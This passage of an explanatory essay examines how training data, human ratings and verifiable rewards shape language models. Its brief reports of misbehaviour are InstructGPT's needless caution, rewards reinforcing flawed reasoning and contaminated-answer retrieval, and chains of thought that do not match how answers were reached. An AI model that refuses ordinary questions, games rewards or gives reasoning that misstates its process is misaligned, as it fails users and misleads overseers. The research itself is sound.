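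Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They found that repeating a strictly filtered dataset up to ten times can give better results than a single pass through the original dataset, which was ten times larger, and concluded that filtering will remain important. But a single pass isn't enough for a model to learn all it can from the larger dataset. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a model with a billion parameters needed about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens before the unfiltered text gave better results.

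Filtering therefore saves computation, and at today's compute budgets it saves a lot. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that models can learn only from text that people have filtered, although people did write most of the text that models learn from.

### Text written by models

Developers also use models to write new training text. After pretraining, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens. It labels about 58% of these synthetic, meaning that a model produced or rewrote them. For one dataset, Ai2 took 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and generated 100 similar problems with solutions for each. A short training run on this material mixed with web text raised the score on MATH's test problems by 13.2 points. A similar run using web pages about mathematics that Qwen3 had rewritten raised it by 18.5 points.

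These gains seem to contradict a well-known 2024 warning from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues about model collapse, in which models get worse when each generation trains on text generated by the previous one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable if the training data contain no human-made material.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that one of 100 web pages is about beekeeping, and that a model reproduces the frequency of every topic perfectly. It writes 100 new pages, each with a 1% chance of being about beekeeping. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is

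$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

If that happens, a second model trained only on the new pages cannot learn about beekeeping, and neither can its successors. If the topic survives, it may disappear in the next round. Eventually, all 100 pages will be about the same topic, with a 1% chance that it is beekeeping.

The same thing happens to quantities such as sentence length. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks by 1% per generation on average, leaving 37% after 100 generations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds that these errors compound, because every new sample comes from a curve that already contains the earlier ones.

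The outcome changes if developers keep the old pages. In the example, suppose that each model adds 100 pages to the collection and the next model trains on all of them. The original page about beekeeping then never disappears. Let $v$ be the variance in a topic's share that comes from writing one set of 100 pages. The first new set makes up half of the collection, the next a third, and so on, so the total variance stays below

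$$v\left(\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots\right)\approx 0.64\,v,$$

however many generations follow. Replacing the pages produces a variance of $v$ in the first generation alone.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) applies this argument to the internet, where new text is mostly added to old text rather than replacing it. The paper cites proofs that, in simple models, errors grow without limit when synthetic data replace real data but stay bounded when synthetic data are added to real data, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Other researchers hold that collapse persists unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. Both sides can be right, because a model may do worse than one trained entirely on real data without getting worse in every generation.

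Developers can also check generated text and keep only the good part. If a model gets 70% of its sums right and a checker removes the wrong ones, the next model can learn from correct sums only. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this mathematically for linear regression, the fitting of straight lines to data. Whether checking helps depends on how much text the model generates, how strict the checker is and whether it is biased. If the checker wrongly favours short answers, for instance, the next model will learn to give short answers.

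Research cited in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) found that checked synthetic data can work considerably better than unchecked data and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. But checking isn't always enough over many rounds of training. In the mathematical experiments in *Spend Wisely* (2025), a reward model selected the generated answers. When the amount of new data stayed the same in every round, performance improved and then declined. Increasing the amount each round made the decline less likely.

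Model collapse is a danger of carelessly reusing model output, and doesn't prove that models can learn only from human text. Avoiding it still requires either a store of original data or a good test of quality, and people usually supply both.

### From curated data to pattern matching

Even if models needed curated data, they might still do more than match patterns. Students also learn from carefully selected textbooks, but that does not mean they can only compare new problems with the exercises.

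A critic could reply that students bring an understanding of the world to their textbooks, while a model has only the text. That may be an important difference between the learners, but the fact that people select the text is not evidence for it.

Selecting training data can help a network learn something more general, as varied data did in the experiments with word puzzles and taxi routes, but it can also encourage pattern matching. Generating 100 variants of each competition problem brings the training data closer to the test, so a higher score afterwards is weak evidence that the model has learned a general method. Training on unfiltered text would not show that a model reasons either. Mohri and colleagues' models may match patterns as much as any others, since most of the experiments measured only how well the models predicted text.

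## Human examples and ratings, and why answers resemble one another

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued the text with three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human judgements, began a story about the frog.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The claim that AI depends on human selection applies most directly to this method, because people judge individual answers.

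### From written answers to a reward model

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who first wrote answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They answered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they had written themselves. GPT-3 then learned to predict these answers token by token, as it had learned to predict web pages.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine model-written answers from best to worst. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

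A separate network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give any answer a score. If answers $A$ and $B$ have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank players by their match results. If $A$ scores 1.5 and $B$ scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives $A$ a 73% chance of being preferred. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log P$ for the answer that the contractor chose. When the difference is 1, this error is 0.31 if the contractor chose $A$ and 1.31 if the contractor chose $B$, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

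In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without any human help. Training changed the language model's weights to increase

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the model gives the answer now and gave it before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without it, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because the model had got worse at several standard tests.

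Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Two contractors who judged the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted contractors' choices with 72% accuracy, and with 70% for contractors whose rankings it had not been trained on. It had therefore learned something the contractors shared, but they were a narrow group, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

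The raters were also following instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written, including one to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction helped make InstructGPT needlessly cautious. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the cannonball's size and weight among the unknowns. GPT-3, which had not been trained on the ratings, had confidently and falsely claimed that pumpkins are strong magnets.

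Some of what InstructGPT learned went beyond its training examples. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, yet it often followed instructions in other languages. The contractors had shown it how to respond to requests, and it could apply this to French because GPT-3 had already learned some French.

### What a thousand examples can teach

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples are enough. They trained LLaMA, a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no ratings or reinforcement learning.

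People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading chatbots of the time on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while post-training teaches it which format and style to use when answering users.

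In the comparison with GPT-4, people preferred GPT-4's answers in 57% of cases. A more basic problem is that people may prefer one chatbot answer to another because of its style, which is what the hypothesis says post-training changes. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) therefore used tests with right answers in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. They then gave both versions new GSM8K problems and had GPT-4o choose between their answers.

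| Training examples | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **LIMA's general examples** | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| **Mathematics problems** | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, apparently because it wrote like a chatbot. But on questions that required combining several facts, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The hypothesis is therefore about right for layout and tone, but wrong if it means a few examples are enough for everything. The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits from the conclusion that more examples help, but the difference between 14.7% and 46.5% is too large to dismiss for that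 reason.

### Experts for hire

Companies that build current models still pay for a great deal of human judgement, and increasingly want it from professionals. Mercor, an American company founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and scientists to assess and improve models' answers. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider, says that Mercor had over 30,000 contractors in February 2026 and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total. Some earn up to $100 an hour. In a Business Insider survey, data workers described such work as often monotonous and chaotic.

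These experts do more than choose between two answers. A lawyer might write a problem about a disputed lease and add a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must cover, such as the notice period and the deposit. A program or another model can then mark thousands of answers against the rubric. Experts can also help design training environments, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software where a model practises a task from start to finish.

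Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by The Information. A Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), adds that about 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models and that about two-thirds goes to contractors. That would be roughly $410 million for contractors in six months. Mercor has competitors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, so the industry spends more than this.

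In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that designs training environments. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks, though people still decide what the environments should contain. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, expects demand for experts to keep growing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), whose company sells human expertise, wrote that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it" and announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion. AI companies' payments for expert judgement are good evidence that they find it worth buying, but we can't tell from them how much a model would improve without it.

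### Models as raters

Models now do part of the rating. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles, such as that an answer should be helpful and should not assist a crime. A model then picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. Zhou and colleagues note that Anthropic trained the early 2023 version of Claude this way.

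In their own study, GPT-4 and human raters judged 50 pairs of answers using the same instructions. GPT-4 agreed with people 78 to 79% of the time, and people agreed with one another 78 to 82% of the time. So GPT-4 could replace one rater about as well as another person could, at least on ordinary chatbot requests. We can't assume this holds for every subject, given GPT-4o's preference for wrong mathematics.

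People still write the principles. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's contractors, and Anthropic's staff wrote the principles for Claude. With AI feedback, people no longer have to apply the rules to each answer, which is most of the labour, but the company still chooses the rules. That choice may even have more influence, because forty contractors will read an instruction in slightly different ways, whereas GPT-4 almost always gave the same verdict when it judged a pair of answers again.

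### How alike the answers are

Critics who call AI "repetitive" may mean that it repeats its training data or that its answers resemble one another. These are separate matters, because a chatbot could tell every user the same story even if that story appeared nowhere in its training data.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this resemblance. They collected open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had each model answer every request 50 times. A program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the similarity is

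$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For a description of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success, word for word.

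Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. A slogan for a new religion and a paragraph about oxygen would differ whoever wrote them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison with pairs that answer the same request but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Answering the same request therefore explains much, but not all, of the measured similarity.

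Counting ideas avoids the difficulty with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by having a model label what each answer to "Write a metaphor involving time" compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared it to a river. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, which were given a slightly different wording, 81% did. The rest used dozens of other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle.

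Rivers are also among the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might well choose them often. Neither study includes a comparable figure for people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid volunteers online, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. There is good evidence that models' answers cluster around a favourite, but it is still unknown how much more they do so than people's answers.

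### How ratings narrow the range

One explanation for why answers resemble one another is that human raters prefer familiar ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people tended to prefer answers that a pretrained model finds more probable, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. More ratings would not remove it, because a reward model that predicted people's preferences perfectly would also reproduce this one.

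The formula for the last stage of training shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before that stage. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability would be proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Now suppose that people like all the answers equally well except for a small bonus for typical ones, $r(y)=\alpha\log p(y)$. The new probability is then proportional to

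$$p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Without this training, a model might write "river" 60% of the time, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10%. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to 89%, 11% and 0.4%, even though nobody thought "river" was a better metaphor.

Reward models can introduce preferences that human raters don't share. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward models predicted the average rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one of several equally good answers higher even when people don't share a preference for it, and optimisation will then favour that answer.

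*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on demonstrations preserved variety and training on preferences then reduced it. After the preference stage, all the answers to a question had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. That can be an improvement when a question has a correct answer. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern in AI fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to written examples, namely 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples can also make answers more varied, and that some models are more varied than the human text they are meant to match.

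Models can usually still give less common answers after this training, and a different prompt can elicit them. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then repeated the requests with five other wordings. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and choose a different one. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers about doubled. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

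A simpler method is to ask for many answers at once. In Verbalized Sampling, a user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and picks among them according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 6% of the possibilities with a single answer, 90% when asked for up to 50 answers, and 84% when asked for probabilities too. Developers can also change the training, for instance by keeping rare but good answers among the preferred examples.

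The sameness therefore comes partly from human selection. It is weak evidence that a model can only match patterns, because the model that writes "river" nine times out of ten can often write something else when asked.

### Setting aims and supplying ability

Since people's ratings change what a model does, it is tempting to conclude that people also supply the ability to do it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to separate the two. They ask how much information one must add to a model before it reaches a given score on a task. The addition can be a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights. They write it as a program $P$ and measure its length in bits:

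$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{length of }P:\ \text{the model }\theta\text{ with }P\text{ scores at least }\delta\text{ on task }T\}.$$

The pretrained models in their experiments solved between 3% and 30% of the GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72%. A program that small can't contain a method for every kind of problem in the test, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

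A control experiment supports this. The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B on the same kinds of examples, starting from either pretrained or random weights. The best score they could reach was 68% from the pretrained weights and 1% from the random ones.

Even a short program may depend on a lot of human effort, because finding it may require trying thousands of human-written solutions to see which few bits help. Full post-training also did more than make existing ability easier to reach. It raised the best score of SmolLM3, a smaller model, from 58% to 83%, though its post-training data included practice problems from the same benchmark.

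*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the hypothesis further and argues that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that the model didn't acquire in pretraining. That is too strong, at least for knowledge, because Raghavendra and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach a model about news events from after its pretraining data ended. A model that had first been trained on multi-step questions was better at using the new facts.

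On this evidence, the claim that AI depends on human selection is largely right about how models are meant to behave. People decide whether a model should answer a question or continue it, how cautious it should sound and which requests it should refuse. When a model does the rating, it applies principles that people wrote. The claim is much weaker about ability, because most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. People contributed to pretraining by writing the text that the model learned from, usually without knowing it would be used that way, rather than by selecting the model's answers.

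Reasoning is the least settled case, since it kept improving with more worked solutions. Those solutions don't all have to come from people. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a few examples taught a one-billion-parameter model how to lay out an answer, and rewards for correct results then improved its reasoning.

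## Training on answers that a program can check

When a program can check whether an answer is right, nobody has to write a sample solution or compare the model's attempts. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward, and developers use it to train reasoning models. If models improved only because people judged their answers, they should not improve with this training.

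### From scores to weights

The model attempts each question several times, with some randomness, and each attempt competes with the others. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the "advantage" of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

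Suppose a model multiplies 23 by 48 four times and gets 1,104, 1,004, 984 and 1,114. Only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If three answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

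The program checks only the final answer. If a faulty calculation happens to produce the right answer, it gets the same reward as a correct solution, so training makes the faulty calculation more likely too.

### Learning with few human examples

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules, and learned by playing against itself. For each position, its network estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move. After each game, training adjusts the network to better predict both the moves that the search rated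 highest and the actual result, so the next search starts from better estimates.

After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. During training, it also discovered the 12 openings that people play most often.

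DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without human demonstrations after pretraining. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual stage of imitating sample answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and use of the required layout. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one solution, it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the beginning, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

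These habits were probably in the pretraining data, although nobody demonstrated them in post-training. The base model, which is the model before post-training, had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had therefore seen many examples of reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions, and that post-training selected and strengthened the good ones.

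Human demonstrations made R1 easier to read than its predecessor, R1-Zero, but not always more accurate. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For R1, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a model used these examples to rewrite more. After training on a few thousand rewritten examples, an early version of R1 scored only 59.0% on AIME. Further training raised this to 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the finished R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

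*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also used no human-written questions. One model both set and solved problems about short Python programs. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to supply one of the three. If the program doubles every number in a list, for example, the model might have to predict the output for [1, 4], find an input that gives [2, 8], or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the programs to check both the problems and the answers.

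The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a problem, the reward for setting it is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight gets 0.125. Impossible problems get no reward. Although all the training problems were about code, the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Across mathematics and coding, the method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier methods that used questions collected by people.

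People still supplied important parts of all three systems:

| | AlphaZero | R1-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | None (random weights) | A pretrained language model | A pretrained language model |
| **Problems** | The game | About 80,000 questions in mathematics, code, science and logic | Three types of problem about Python programs |
| **Checker** | The rules of the game | Known answers and tests for code | Python |
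| **Other choices** | The search procedure and the way the network receives the board | The instruction to reason before answering | The reward for setting problems |

AlphaZero is a clear counterexample to the general claim that machine learning needs curated human data. But the rules of chess both generate new positions and determine who has won, and few problems outside games have rules that do both. R1-Zero and Absolute Zero support the narrower conclusion that a model already trained on human text can get better at reasoning without human solutions.

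### New ability or better odds

R1-Zero's score could have risen because the model learned to solve new problems, or because it became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

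A model with $p=0.02$ fails 98% of the time on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Someone or something still has to find a successful attempt among the hundred, which matters when people use AI for research.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

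Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises the rate for A to 90% and lowers the rate for B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but the average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50% because the model no longer solves B.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave a high probability to the solutions the trained versions wrote. They concluded that current training makes a model more efficient without giving it new ways to reason. A small model that instead learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions was consistently better than its base model, even with many attempts.

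One objection is that a model given enough attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and by this measure the trained models did better for every $k$. But lucky guesses don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the solutions to the 25 hardest school problems that one base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

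Average scores can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model learned to solve some but lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's score.

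This is good evidence that training can do more than the averages suggest, but 256 failures don't prove that a model has no chance of solving a problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, all 256 will fail 77% of the time. A model that later solves the problem may already have been able to produce the solution, but very rarely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. It can now regularly solve a problem that it almost never solved before, even though it has not learned a new kind of step.

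The length of training and the choice of problems may also matter. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would give a different result. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes ProRL, a study of prolonged training, as arguing that base models keep up only in specialised areas that their pretraining covered well, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash* itself found that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve, in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to how the advantage is calculated. A model gets no signal from problems it never solves, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. The paper argues that a curriculum can overcome this.

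Studies of the networks' internal activity have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were nearly inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' output but not how they represent arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, because a network might develop new features for organising a solution while still detecting errors in the same way.

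Even a new ability of this kind might not count against the pattern-matching claim. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear whether models can learn completely new skills. Under Chang and colleagues' definition, combining familiar parts is still pattern matching if the result lies within coverage.

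### Rewards at random

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding answers at random raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points on a test called MATH-500, even though random rewards give the model no information about which answers are right. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models generally improved little or got worse without informative rewards.

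Before it was trained with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, but these answers were right more often than the others. The training eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. When the researchers skipped this training and made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 percentage points.

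Random rewards should favour good and bad habits equally, so the changes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues think they don't because the training method limits each update to changing a token's probability by a fixed fraction of its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to 72% or rise to 100%, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed the limit, accuracy no longer rose reliably.

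Other researchers suspect contamination. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards led to stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. But the review also cites researchers who found gains in other model families and considered the effect of the limit too small to explain them.

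Some of the improvement may come from a poor starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format. In an online critique of several such studies, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

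All these explanations attribute the gains to the starting model, since random rewards contain no information about mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by training copies of a model saved at different stages of its development. The earliest copies barely improved with either random or correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards, but some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy only when they started from still later copies.

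Correct rewards still did clearly better than uninformative ones on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Uninformative rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains in Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability. This caution also applies to Absolute Zero's reported gains, because the main figures come from Qwen models.

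### Right answers after wrong steps

If training rewards only the final answer, the chain of thought before it doesn't have to be a sound argument. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested how much the written steps matter. They trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

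In the training text, each route came after a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds together the number of steps from the start and the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, and it explores the cell with the lowest total. Because these rules are exact, a program can check every line of a record that a trained network writes.

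The researchers trained another network on the same mazes and routes, but paired each maze with the record from a different maze. This is like a textbook that gives the right answer to every exercise but shows the working for a different one.

| Training text | Correct routes | Correct routes with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| **Routes only** | 10.0% | – |
| **Routes and correct records** | 79.9% | 97.7% |
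| **Routes and records from other mazes** | 83.3% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning on correct routes then raised accuracy to 89.6% for the network trained with correct records and to 99.5% for the network trained with mismatched records. It didn't consistently raise the share of valid records. For a network trained with correct records of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

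Written steps can therefore improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't reach its answers by following those steps. The researchers suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content. As they mismatched a larger share of the records, accuracy first fell and then rose again. It is still unclear why irrelevant records help. Perhaps the extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers.

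Chains of thought can still affect the answer, as in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment with equations, where errors in the written working carried through. The mazes are also a narrow task, although Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Like the "mirage" study from the same university, their work is a reason not to treat text that looks like reasoning as proof of reasoning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, makes this argument about reasoning models in general. DeepSeek says that R1's lively first-person style mainly reflects the company's design choices.

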